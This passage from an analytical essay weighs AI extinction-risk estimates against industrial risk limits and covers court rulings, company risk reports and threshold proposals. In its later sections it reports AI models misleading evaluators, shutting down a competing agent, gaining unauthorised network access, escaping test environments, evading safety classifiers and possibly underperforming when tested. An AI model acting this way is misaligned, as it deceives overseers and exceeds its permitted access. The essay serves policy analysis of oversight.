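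The case for regulation assumes the least. It requires only that governments can lower the risk at an acceptable cost without driving the work to places with weaker rules. An estimate far below 10% is enough, because a rule that removes part of a 0.1% risk of extinction at low cost is worth having. NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World* reports that Russell has asked governments to set acceptable risk levels for each type of consequence, which would at least distinguish a financial crash from human extinction.

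Requiring proof of safety goes further. In Koch's article, Russell wants developers to show, before they deploy a product, that the risk of losing control is below a defined threshold. If no method can show this, the rule amounts to a ban. Russell believes that a "long, narrow, difficult technology path" can make superintelligent AI safe, and that the rule would push companies towards it. Häggström, by contrast, sees no available testing method that overcomes the problems he describes.

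The threshold also has to be achievable. A small chance that a company's safety argument is flawed can by itself raise the total risk to about one in a million, a hundred times Russell's limit of one in 100 million. A regulator that applied his limit literally would reject nearly every application, however good the system was. It could instead require particular safeguards and design checks, as the FAA does for software whose failure rate nobody can measure.

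The case for stopping also depends on whether a halt would cover everyone who could build the dangerous system, whether governments could verify it, and whether the time gained would make AI safer. If researchers learn nothing useful during a ten-year halt, the original risk returns when it ends, and people have gone without the benefits for a decade. Most respondents in the Australian survey supported a ten-year delay, but the question was about a delay that would cut the risk by nine-tenths.

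## The reply that the estimates are not risk assessments

Russell's ratio, the Russian roulette comparison and the "no other industry" argument compare someone's estimate with an industrial risk limit. Critics reply that the two aren't comparable, because engineers calculate the risk of a reactor accident in a way that others can check, while a p(doom) is an opinion expressed as a percentage. People who think AI is dangerous can accept this. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is offering a "gut feeling".

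### Past cases, theory and track record

Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), give the fullest version of the reply in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They don't mind academics or companies making such forecasts, but they object to governments acting on them, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. If two people announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, for example, nobody would change the law before asking for their evidence.

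They say a forecaster can convince a sceptic only with past cases, a theory, or personal judgement backed by a good record.

Car insurers estimate risk from past accidents among similar drivers, and a different choice of comparison group might change the estimate by 20%. The choice is harder for a one-off political event. Someone forecasting in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro could have looked at failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. For AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligence or would lose control of it.

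A theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. AI forecasters have no comparable physics. Some estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the human brain, and then assuming a figure for the brain. Even if both assumptions are right, they can't be used to estimate whether people could control such an AI.

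The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement. A forecaster who can't explain an estimate may still deserve trust after being right about many other things. However, skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI, and if a forecast of extinction came true, no one would be alive to score it. Narayanan and Kapoor also use a thought experiment to argue that a track record is little help in telling whether someone overestimates the probability of rare events.

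Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other never reports less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. They answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each is scored on the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. It would take on the order of a hundred million questions to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher. That number is proportional to 1/ε⁴, where ε is the lowest probability the second forecaster will report.

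The result weakens a 10% estimate less than it first seems to. If both forecasters answered the same questions, luck would affect them almost equally, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough. If the second forecaster's minimum were 10% instead of 1%, about 1,000 shared questions would be enough. A keen forecaster could answer that many, so a general habit of calling unlikely things 10% likely would be detectable. But a forecaster without that habit could still be badly wrong about AI in particular.

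The forecasts also vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI specialists' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. Three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Spread over 78 years, the specialists' range is about 1 in 31,000 to 1 in 610 a year. The low end is about a third of HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public, and the high end is 16 times the limit. Whether the estimated risk exceeds the limit therefore depends on which specialist's estimate is used.

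Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They also say that a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment in the AI safety community. These biases are plausible, but Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons for underestimating the risk. For example, an AI company's staff have careers and shares that depend on its products.

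They also argue that scoring rules push estimates up. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability gets an infinite penalty if it happens. They conclude that an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of the range. But the rule rewards reporting the mean, as they acknowledge in a footnote. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% should say about 0.5%.

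People could misread even a sound estimate. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say 15% is about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist. In their view, experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

One reader adds, in a comment under the essay, that a government choosing a policy needs to know how much that policy would change the risk, which a p(doom) does not measure. For asteroids, one can estimate the danger if nobody intervenes and then the effect of deflecting one. AI has no such natural baseline, because people create the danger and companies already work on making their products controllable in order to sell them.

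The two authors make a strong case that nobody has derived a figure like 10% from data or a tested theory. This does not show that the risk is low, and they don't claim it does.

### What an engineer would ask for

The table compares a typical p(doom) with the assessment of a nuclear reactor.

| Part of the assessment | Nuclear reactor | Typical p(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| Defined system | One plant, with known equipment and procedures | Future AI from any developer |
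| Accident sequences | Thousands, each followed from the first fault to the outcome | A few scenarios, or none |
| Failure data | Records of pumps, valves and generators that failed | None for superintelligence, some for weaker models |
| Stated uncertainty | A range around the estimate | Usually none |
| Independent review | Outsiders can check and change the inputs | Outsiders can question the reasons but rarely recalculate the number |

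Most of these gaps follow from the first. An analyst can't list the ways a system might fail, or count how often its parts have failed, before anyone knows what the system will be. A speaker could fill some of the other gaps today, for instance by giving a range and publishing the reasoning behind it.

Hubinger's statement in September 2026 prompted two software engineers to make a similar complaint. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) argues that most people who hear "10%" from the head of a safety team assume the figure is based on expertise and evidence. During the Covid pandemic, epidemiologists could study infected populations and earlier outbreaks, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI. Gold also cites Bryan Cantrill, who considered it irresponsible for technologists to spread fear in this way.

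Gold agrees that AI poses serious risks and wants people to warn about them without "made-up" numbers. But warnings without numbers can be vague. Christiano called the risk of a takeover within three years "high", which could mean 5% or 50%. Gold also points out that Hubinger finished university only in 2019. This matters little, because Hinton has worked in the field for about half a century and found the same 10% reasonable. By Gold's own argument, a senior researcher's estimate would lack evidence too.

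Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that talk of speculative existential risks is displacing established safety engineering, especially in military AI. They follow Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technologists' job ends once they have quantified a risk, and society's representatives decide how much of it to accept.

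Khlaaf and West say that AI companies and AI safety organisations have taken over both jobs. In their account, these groups cite an arms race with China and existential risk to justify adopting AI quickly under weaker standards, and terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" lose the precise meaning they have in engineering. Khlaaf and West want any AI used in weapons or critical infrastructure to meet the standards that already apply there.

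This is a good argument against letting a company choose its own limit. It doesn't defend the AI industry, because many AI systems would be too unsafe for military use by those standards. The claim about displacement is harder to support as a general point, because a government can require reliable targeting software and also prepare for a loss of control over superintelligence. Russell, for example, warns about extinction and also wants AI to meet limits modelled on nuclear ones.

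Defenders of the insiders' estimates also point out that industrial figures depend on judgement, such as a nuclear analyst's assumption about how often both emergency generators fail together. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the two kinds of estimate differ only in degree, at least in the choice of past cases.

The defenders are right that industrial figures are not pure measurements, but a 10% credence still falls well short of the standard of those figures. The failure rate of a single generator comes from real machines, and anyone who dislikes the assumption about the generators can replace it and recalculate the result. A p(doom) is usually one judgement covering the whole question.

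### Musk v. Altman

A federal court in California considered a version of this dispute in 2026. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, had sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, claiming that it had betrayed its original charitable purpose. Stuart Russell was Musk's only expert witness on AI technology, according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026).

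OpenAI asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to exclude Russell's testimony. Its motion called his views "speculative" and "alarmist", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. The Midas Project, a campaign group, accused OpenAI of hypocrisy, because Altman and Russell had both signed a 2023 statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The accusation is fair when applied to the word "alarmist". But the statement gave no probability, so Altman could consistently sign it and object to a numerical estimate.

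Russell's own testimony gave OpenAI's objection some support. In a deposition on 2 December 2025, a lawyer asked whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk of extinction. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes Russell as replying "that's the right question". He said he did not know where the economist Daron Acemoglu's 25% came from, except that it was a best guess. When the lawyer asked again, Russell said giving a percentage was "very difficult", partly because nobody understands how these systems work.

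He reached the opposite conclusion to OpenAI's. He said that humanity would accept a risk of about 1 in 100 million a year, and that nothing the experts or chief executives say gives reason to think AI is anywhere near that. Starr once proposed the same figure as a design target for nuclear power, but his figure was for one person's risk of death.

At a hearing on 13 March 2026, OpenAI's lawyer said Russell put the risk at 1–3% a year over ten years. The lawyer argued that the estimate had no scientific basis and might make jurors fear for themselves and their families. Local News Matters reports that Musk's side gave no figure of its own and said Russell had cited industry leaders' estimates only to support his view that there was a risk.

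The 1–3% a year may not be independent of those same leaders' estimates. It adds up to 9.6–26% over ten years, close to the 10–25% that Axios attributes to Amodei, so somebody may have converted that range into a yearly one.

On 25 March, Gonzalez Rogers ruled on Russell's evidence in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which divides it into four opinions. She allowed the first three: that AI is a transformative technology, that it poses substantial risks without further progress in controlling it, and that companies and governments have strong incentives to pursue it anyway. She excluded the fourth, that the risks could become catastrophic if nobody adequately addressed them.

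OpenAI had raised three kinds of objection, with different results:

- **Relevance.** The judge rejected this objection to Russell's opinions. She found that his views on AI's power and risks related directly to Musk's theory of the case.
- **Reliability.** OpenAI called the fourth opinion "speculative and unreliable". The judge did not rule on whether anyone can estimate the risk of extinction scientifically. Musk's side had confirmed that Russell did not adopt the probabilities as his own, and she held that an expert may not simply pass on what other people have said out of court.
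- **Prejudice.** She also found that the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed the opinion's value as evidence, to the extent that it relied on "unsupported assertions" of such probabilities.

The written grounds were therefore hearsay and prejudice. The hearsay ruling partly concerns reliability, because Russell had not analysed the figures he repeated, but it is not a finding that the figures are wrong.

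Musk's lawyer Steven Molo tried again on 30 April, before the jury came in. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that the judge barred Russell from discussing "extinction" or "catastrophe". She told Molo that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", though a federal court might hold one some day. That reason concerns relevance to this lawsuit. She also said Russell could testify to the risks she had "found credible", which suggests some doubt about the others, but the written order contains no such finding.

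Russell took the stand the following week, after Musk had testified that AI could kill everyone. AP reports that Russell told the jury about discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and chatbot users who become psychotic, and described the race to develop AGI as a threat to humanity.

OpenAI's success in court only weakly supports the reply. It shows that a court may keep insiders' percentages from a jury when the expert presenting them won't vouch for them. The court did not have to decide whether an expert could give a personal estimate and explain how they reached it. The concern about prejudicing a jury also does not apply to a regulator.

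### The companies' own words as evidence

In November 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under California's Unfair Competition Law. They avoid part of Russell's problem by quoting the defendants. According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, they want a court to stop the companies from further developing their most advanced models. Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond.

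The case does rely on insiders' estimates. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* accuses the companies of assigning "intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation, including the death of every human being. It then cites Amodei's 25% estimate, which is not an estimate of the chance of extinction.

American courts generally allow a party's own statements as evidence against it, which may overcome a hearsay objection. Amodei's remark could then be used against Anthropic, but using it against Google would be harder. The remark would still be a best guess with no published method. The plaintiffs say that science and independent experts support the companies' warnings, so they may have to defend the estimates themselves as well as prove that the executives gave them.

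Much of the case does not depend on any probability estimate. The complaint describes AI agents that escaped OpenAI's test environments in July 2026 and hacked another company's platform, and it says the developers have no reliable way to control their systems. It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be more than the whole insurance industry could cover. Companies have legal reasons to mention remote risks to investors, so the warning is better evidence of how bad an incident could be than of how likely it is.

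In the complaint's version of the "no other industry" argument, no other industry may regulate itself or treat the development of its unsafe products as inevitable. A judge could accept this argument without deciding whether the chance of extinction is 10% or 0.1%.

### Who has to prove what

In his deposition, Russell puts the burden of proof on the developer: a company that cannot show its product is safe enough should not go ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on whoever wants the government to restrict AI, which is why they examine only the reasons for thinking that estimates are too high.

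Governments use both rules. An airliner's maker must satisfy a regulator before the aircraft carries passengers, and doubt counts against the maker. Someone who publishes ordinary software needs no licence, and a government that wants to stop them must give a reason. The disagreement is partly about whether AI is more like an airliner or ordinary software.

Something has to trigger the stricter rule, or anyone could block any project by describing a disaster and demanding proof that it won't happen. A credible scenario could be the trigger, without any estimate of its probability, since HSE uses such scenarios when it knows too little for an ordinary risk assessment. HSE can also act on a suspected danger that a reasonable employer might dispute. So governments sometimes restrict people on the basis of disputed beliefs, which counts against the strictest reading of Narayanan and Kapoor's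 principle.

Loss of control over AI is a more credible scenario than an alien landing. AI agents have already escaped from test environments, and Hubinger says that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. These facts don't show that extinction is likely, but they give a regulator grounds to ask developers what would prevent the next escape from doing more damage.

Critics of the companies are only partly right that the missing risk assessment is itself a failure by other industries' standards. Regulators have approved reactors and aircraft software without a calculated accident or failure rate, but only with other protections in place. A developer can therefore reasonably say that it has no meaningful probability to offer, provided it gives other evidence of safety.

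Uncertainty about the estimates also makes it harder to reassure the public. One reader asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could call the forecasts unreliable and yet be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. They have a partial defence, because one can know that a measure raises or lowers a risk without knowing how large the risk is, just as a driver can know that worn brakes are dangerous without seeing accident statistics. But whether restrictions would raise or lower the risk is in dispute, and Narayanan and Kapoor leave the argument for their view to a later essay.

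### Ninety per cent sure that there is no danger

A vague probability estimate can still rule out some numbers. In an interview reported by Fortune, Hinton called his 10–20% chance of an AI takeover a "wild guess", but said the probability was very likely more than 1% and less than 99%. Jan Leike said he would probably give the same range as his interviewer, who gave an even vaguer 10–90% and admitted to not having spent much time on it. Neither Hinton nor Leike can say whether 15% is a better estimate than 30%, but both are confident that one in a million is too low.

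Hinton added that pretty much all the experts could agree on his range, but a quarter of the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 1% or below. His range is his own belief, and someone else can just as sincerely believe the risk is much lower.

Even so, a sceptic needs to be very confident to get down to the levels that industries accept. Suppose someone is 90% sure that AI poses no danger of extinction, but thinks there is a 10% chance that Hubinger's estimate of 10% within a decade is right. Their overall credence in extinction within the decade is:

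(0.9 × 0) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.01, or 1%

A 1% risk spread over ten years is about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times HSE's limit for a member of the public. The table shows how the result changes if this person has less confidence in Hubinger's estimate and is otherwise sure there is no danger.

| Chance that the 10% estimate is right | Overall credence over ten years | Annual equivalent | Compared with HSE's 1 in 10,000 |
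|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | About 1 in 1,000 | 10 times higher |
| 1% | 0.1% | About 1 in 10,000 | About the same |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | About 1 in 100,000 | A tenth |

To stay within the limit, the sceptic must therefore be at least about 99% sure that the pessimists are wrong. The limit applies to the death of one person, and any stricter limit for killing everyone would require more confidence.

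The alien example shows how this method can go wrong. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the two people who announced an 80% chance of a landing within ten years are right. The listener's credence in a landing in that period is then at least 0.08%, and the two could have raised it just by announcing a higher number. The calculation is only as reliable as the weight the listener gives the claim, and that weight should depend on the reasons offered. A listener who has heard no good reason can choose a weight far below 1 in 1,000. Someone who finds the case for AI risk as empty as the case for an alien landing can do the same, but has to explain why so many people who know the technology find the AI case persuasive.

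The 1% also obscures this person's actual belief that the risk is either zero or 10%. Bates makes a similar point in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* about estimates that combine very uncertain steps. Bates calculates a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but warns that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. In the example above, the mean is 1% and the median is zero.

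A regulator would normally use the mean, as the NRC does, because a small chance of a high accident rate raises the average number of accidents. But the split does affect what to do next. If research could show whether the danger is real, the person's estimate would change to either zero or 10%, and it could be worth spending a lot on that research before building the system.

Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of this arithmetic. They say that no number here is good enough to justify a costly policy, and the 90% in the example is itself a guess. They don't claim to be 90% sure there is no danger. The example is a reply to people who think that doubting a 10% estimate makes the risk negligible, but it gives a government no way to choose the weights.

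A government may not need exact weights. A doctoral researcher commenting on the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and AI critic, suggests first working out how high the risk would have to be to change a decision, and only then estimating the risk. Requiring companies to report escaped AI agents is cheap, so it could be worthwhile even if the risk of extinction were far below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies like this, which help even if the risk is negligible.

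The objection that the numbers are unreliable matters most for the proposal for a ten-year halt. On Toby Ord's figures, which are also credences, a halt would expose humanity to about 0.8% extra risk from other dangers. Leaving aside AI's other benefits, someone with Hubinger's 10% credence should support the halt if it removed at least about a twelfth of the AI risk. The person in the example, whose credence is 1%, should support it only if it removed at least four-fifths. At the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, even a halt that removed all of the AI risk would not be worth it.

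## What AI companies assess and accept instead

No AI company or regulator appears to have adopted a numerical limit on the probability of an AI catastrophe. Companies instead test what a new model can do. If it reaches a capability threshold, a level of ability they consider dangerous, they add safeguards designed for that level. They then describe the remaining risk in words such as "low".

### From a test result to a safeguard

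Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September 2026, is a recent example. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with catastrophic potential and use it. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind of weapon. These definitions come from the *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic publishes this kind of safety document with each model.

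The process has four steps:

1. **Tests.** Anthropic runs automated tests and may also measure how much a model helps people with a task, or ask outside experts to try to get dangerous help from it. The CB-2 tests for Opus 5 included designing RNA sequences and predicting whether altered virus shells would still package genetic material.
2. **Result.** According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the new model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier. It still had several of the weaknesses that had led Anthropic to decide that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2.
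3. **Classification.** Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It finds it hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, so it assumes that its stronger models do.
4. **Safeguards.** For CB-1 models, Anthropic uses classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous content) in real time, rewards people who report ways around them, and protects the model against theft. Opus 5.5 has the same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier models. Organisations whose legitimate research is blocked can apply for verification, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026).

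With the CB-1 safeguards in place, Anthropic called the remaining risk from Opus 5 in this category "low but still not negligible".

A company can follow these steps without estimating how many people will try to build a weapon or how often they will get past the classifiers. American rules for chemical plants also require safeguards without setting a maximum probability for an accident. But a government agency writes those rules, whereas Anthropic writes and revises its own thresholds and decides whether a model has reached them. The changes listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, include new thresholds for novel weapons and for the automation of AI research.

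Outsiders can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to extensive non-public data when it examined the risk from AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thinks those models may plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

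### What "low" means

Anthropic also rates the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It rates this risk as "low" for Opus 5.5. It gives no probability for this rating in the card's executive summary, and refers readers to the August Risk Report for the reasoning.

The argument in the Risk Report consists of eight claims, which Anthropic also states in words. One is that a severe, pervasive misalignment that its tests have missed is "very unlikely". Another is that, if such a misalignment exists, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it. Readers can interpret these phrases very differently. One might take them to mean a 1 in 20 chance of hidden misalignment and a 60% chance that the safeguards work, which leaves a risk of catastrophe of up to 2%. Another might take them to mean 1 in 1,000 and 75%,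 which leaves a risk of up to 1 in 4,000, or 80 times lower. Both figures are upper bounds because a misaligned model might lack the ability to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to ITmedia's Japanese news report *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. In controlled tests, Mythos 5 had misled evaluators about the quality of its work and shut down a competing AI agent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

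In those incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While collecting material for an outside review by METR, it discovered a group of transcripts that it had missed, and these contained a fourth. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

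Other evidence supports the rating. Opus 5.5 has the best score so far on Anthropic's automated audit, which tests a model's behaviour in thousands of simulated situations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) adds that the model is much less likely than other recent ones to exceed its permissions or take actions that are hard to reverse.

Anthropic also monitored Opus 5 in use inside the company and caught occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. These occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 monitored outputs, always to complete the user's task. At that rate, a million outputs a day could include up to 100 such attempts. Nobody can calculate how many minor evasions to expect for each catastrophe, whereas a nuclear engineer can trace how a failed pump might damage the core.

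Good test results are also weaker evidence if a model detects that it is being tested. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has warned that models may recognise tests more often than researchers believe. A model that recognises a test could behave better than usual, or deliberately perform worse if the test measures dangerous abilities.

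Outside reviewers have checked the rating, but on limited terms. METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and the researchers say they changed none of their conclusions during the company's review process. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says METR questions the Risk Report's methodology but affirms that the risk is low.

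### "Low" and "more than 10%"

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is compatible with his employer's "low" rating, because the rating covers present models and his estimate includes future ones. NASA's managers, by contrast, gave a lower risk figure than its engineers did for the same Shuttle, so at least one figure was wrong.

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of extinction is 1 in 10,000 in the first year and doubles every year after that:

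| Year | Risk in that year | Total risk so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 0.08% | 0.15% |
| 7 | 0.64% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 5.1% | 9.9% |

In year 1, a company could correctly rate the risk from its current models as low while its staff correctly put the risk for the decade at about 10%. About half of the total risk falls in the last year, so the company's ratings could look reassuring for most of the decade. The ratings would protect people only if the company noticed the increase and stopped early enough.

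People disagree about whether Anthropic would stop. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticises the third version of its policy, adopted in 2026, for dropping the commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risk. According to thezvi, Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. In an earlier post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi describes the new policy as a plan rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

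Neither the system card nor the Risk Report gives a rating for superintelligence or for the whole industry. The Risk Report covers the models Anthropic had at the time, including some unreleased ones. Hubinger's estimate covers AI from any developer, so even an accurate rating of "low" for every Anthropic model would leave out part of the risk he is estimating.

### The New York hearing

On 5 October 2026, former AI company staff testified about the risk from AI at a New York City Council hearing on a group of AI bills proposed by the council's speaker, Julie Menin. Jacob Coxon, who had given no probability when he resigned from Anthropic, said that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI "on the current path", and that this could end in extinction. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, puts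 the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three. Neither gave a time frame.

Logan Graham, head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, testified under oath, as did policy officials from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own’* (2026) reports Menin's statement that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to come only after the council threatened them with subpoenas. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI sent nobody, despite a subpoena.

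Menin asked each witness to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario". Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied that she did not know. She said it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable", and that developers should not train a model unless they can make "an extremely strong case" that people can keep it under control. Menin called the answer "flippant at best". Dwyer repeated that the percentage did not matter and said that what mattered was OpenAI's commitment to safety (KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026)).

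None of the other witnesses gave a figure either, and Menin concluded that no company there could quantify the risk of "something cataclysmic". Graham told the council that getting AI wrong has real consequences and that companies must work relentlessly on the science of reducing the risks. Alice Friend of Google supported a comprehensive federal framework. Ya Libnan does not report what Shane Cahill of Meta said about the size of the risk.

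Dwyer's answer is more reasonable than Menin acknowledged. If 1% and 20% are both unacceptable, OpenAI doesn't need to know which is right before it decides to reduce the risk. Her answer also implies that an acceptable risk is below 1%, which is as close as any of the four companies came to stating a limit. But she did not say how far below, or over what period. A 0.5% risk would pass her test as worded, but if that were the risk for a single year, it would be 50 times HSE's limit for a member of the public. To know when it has reduced the risk enough, OpenAI would need either a number or some other standard that outsiders can check.

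Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the council a reason to doubt standards that depend on test scores. He said that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July had "reasonable-looking scores" on their alignment tests, and that OpenAI took days to discover what they had done.

### Using a risk limit to set a capability threshold

In 2024, 16 AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. The wording let them base these on a model's capabilities instead of a probability, and the leading companies did. Koessler and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether such thresholds keep the risk to an acceptable level. A company can also set a limit in words, such as a rule to proceed only if the risk is low, but Koessler and colleagues found such limits very uncommon in regulation.

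They recommend that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable and then work out which capabilities would exceed it. Suppose that *n* people a year would use a model to attempt a catastrophic attack, that a share *s* of them would get past the safeguards, and that the model's help would raise each one's chance of success by *u*. If the risk is small, then approximately:

added yearly risk = *n* × *s* × *u*

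If *n* is 50 and *u* is 1 in 1,000, a model without safeguards would add a 5% yearly risk. To keep the added risk at or below 1 in 10,000, the safeguards would have to stop 99.8% of attempts. A more capable model that raised each attacker's chance of success by 1 in 100 would need safeguards that stopped 99.98%. A company that could demonstrate only 99.8% would therefore set its capability threshold at the first model's level and would not release a more capable model until it had better safeguards.

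These numbers are all invented, and real ones would be very hard to find. If *n* could be anything from 5 to 500, the safeguards for the first model would have to stop somewhere between 98% and 99.98% of attempts. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now and to use the risk limit only as one consideration in setting them. General-purpose AI also has many useful applications, so any limit requires difficult choices about how much harm to accept in return for benefits and how much to spend on preventing harm.

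Koessler and colleagues still see advantages in stating a limit. A company that has set one in advance will find it harder to decide later that whatever risk it has measured is acceptable. It can also compare different dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and spend more on reducing the one further above the limit. As risk estimates improve, companies could rely on them more directly. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimate claim to set the limit, because the public bears the risk.

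In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, are more doubtful that an estimate can produce a clear threshold for a rare or new kind of catastrophe. They expect a very broad range instead, and recommend leaving a margin of safety. In the example above, a cautious company would plan for 500 attackers rather than 50. Anthropic does something similar when it treats a model as CB-1 without being sure it qualifies.

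The Berkeley researchers want companies, governments and other affected groups to set "good, not perfect" thresholds together soon, but they do not propose a single numerical limit. They also count large-scale discrimination and misinformation among the risks that could become intolerable. A limit on the probability of extinction would not cover those harms, and company policies concentrate on sudden catastrophes instead.

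The 2026 review *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* identifies unresolved problems and deliberately proposes no solutions. It describes how organisations in other fields usually set their criteria for acceptable risk first, then analyse the risk and compare it with those criteria. The review finds that new safety practices at AI companies often depart from established risk management or may even undermine it. Anthropic judges its own models against its thresholds, and it revised those thresholds between one Risk Report and the next. This does not show that Anthropic changed them to let a model pass, but having an outside body set the criteria would remove the doubt.

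### The European code and safety cases

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closest to an official rule on acceptable risk. Its second draft, which Raman and colleagues quote, called for developers to state when they would stop developing or deploying a model because they could not keep its risk below "an unacceptable level". The final code of July 2025 likewise requires developers that sign it to set their own criteria for acceptable risk, define them at least partly by model capabilities, and use them to decide whether to proceed. Developers may also use probability estimates, but the code does not set a maximum probability.

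Dwyer's standard at the hearing, "an extremely strong case" that people can control a model, resembles what engineers call a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The eight claims in Anthropic's Risk Report already have much the same form, but they concern models that exist. Dwyer's standard would require a developer to make the argument before training a model, which matters if a model could escape control during testing.

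OpenAI could make a safety case without answering Menin's question, because a safety case doesn't require a calculated probability of catastrophe. But somebody has to decide how strong the case must be, because even a small chance that the argument is flawed can account for most of the remaining risk, as with the collider safety reports.
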